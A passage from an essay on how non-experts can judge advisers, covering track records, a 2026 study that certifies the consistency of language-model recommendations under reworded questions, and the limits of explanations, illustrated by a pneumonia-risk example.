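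Levy replies that track records rarely settle the disputes that trouble people. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Experts still disagree about the effects of Covid lockdowns, so a novice cannot judge them just by counting their correct predictions. Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's kinds of evidence only to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to a scientist who works there. If they start out trusting the wrong institutions, the same methods will lead them to the wrong experts.

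This argument is convincing about long public disputes, which often last because no easy test exists. It matters less to a patient with two conflicting diagnoses if a biopsy will settle the question next week. But it casts doubt on the hope that a novice can rely on an expert's reasons when no record covers the case, since judging those reasons usually takes more expertise than reading a score.

### Testing advice that nobody can score

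People often ask language models for advice on questions with no agreed answer. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to test one such recommendation without looking inside the model or asking it to explain. They define epistemic warrant as how widely a recommendation is supported across the original question and narrower and broader versions of it. They estimate this with a "reliance certificate", based on a program that varies the question and records whether the model's preference changes.

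Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. The tests come in four tiers:

| Tier | Change to the question | Example | Category if the preference first changes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | None | Ask again ten times | No Warrant |
| T1 | New wording, same decision | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| T2 | A narrower case | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
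| T3 | A broader or related case | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets Strong Warrant. The category helps a user decide what to check. If the model's preference changes for engineering students, she needs to check what the student will study. If it changes only for high-school students, she can use the advice for a college student but should not pass it on to a friend whose child is 15.

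Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, received Strong Warrant for 36 of its recommendations and No Warrant for 25. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B received No Warrant for 81. The certificates sometimes contradicted the models' stated confidence. When asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100% confidence but changed their preference both when the question was repeated and when it was reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but it kept the same preference in every test.

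Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc could only check the categories indirectly. About 20 people answered each of the 100 questions, and they tended to agree more when the certificate was stronger. The correlation was positive for all seven models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.59, although the lowest could have been chance. For another 40 questions, experts had approved the right category in advance. The six models in that test received it 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% if the experts' categories were shuffled. Where the experts had identified a better option, models always recommended it when their certificate was above No Warrant.

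That last result is the most encouraging, because agreement among ordinary people is weak evidence that advice is right. People can share a prejudice, and a model that learned from their writing can repeat it consistently. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might receive Strong Warrant for everything. A limited set of tests can also miss the one situation that would change the preference, so the certificate may be stronger than it should be. They do not offer the certificate as a rule for when to act, since an irreversible choice may need stronger evidence than a reversible one.

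A certificate of this kind might not have caught the pneumonia mistake, because a steady preference can rest on a systematic error. A model that had learned from those patients could rate asthma as protective every time a doctor asked, however she worded the question and whatever the patient's age. It might receive Strong Warrant for a recommendation that would kill people. Frequent changes of preference are still a good reason to doubt advice.

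### When reasons are the best evidence available

Reasons can make up for a missing record when they connect a new case to things people have already tested. Before the first Moon landing, nobody had a record of landing people there, but engineers could still have good grounds for confidence because they had tested the engines and other parts separately and could calculate how these would work together. Similarly, a doctor may have a patient whose combination of illnesses no trial has covered. If she knows how the body clears each of two drugs, she can work out whether one is likely to interfere with the other. An adviser that understands its subject can also apply what it knows about familiar cases to an unfamiliar one.

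Reasons are also useful for showing that a record does not apply. Once the pneumonia researchers knew about intensive care, they could see that the models' test scores were no guide to what would happen to asthma patients at home. They could see this without knowing the true risk at home. Finding one serious flaw in a record often takes less knowledge than showing that an adviser is right, and it may be enough to justify caution.

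But an argument about what should happen is a poor reason to skip a test that people can run safely. The argument that AI weather models would fail in record-breaking heat was sensible, but better tests contradicted it. If a hospital can run a new program for three months before anyone acts on its advice, an excellent explanation of why the program should work is no reason to skip that trial.

A fluent explanation is most dangerous when it makes a test seem unnecessary. Suppose someone had asked a language model why pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. It might have answered that people with asthma notice breathing problems early, see a doctor sooner, and often take steroids that reduce inflammation in the lungs. A busy doctor could easily believe this and send the next asthma patient home. She would find the mistake only by asking where the patients in the data were treated.
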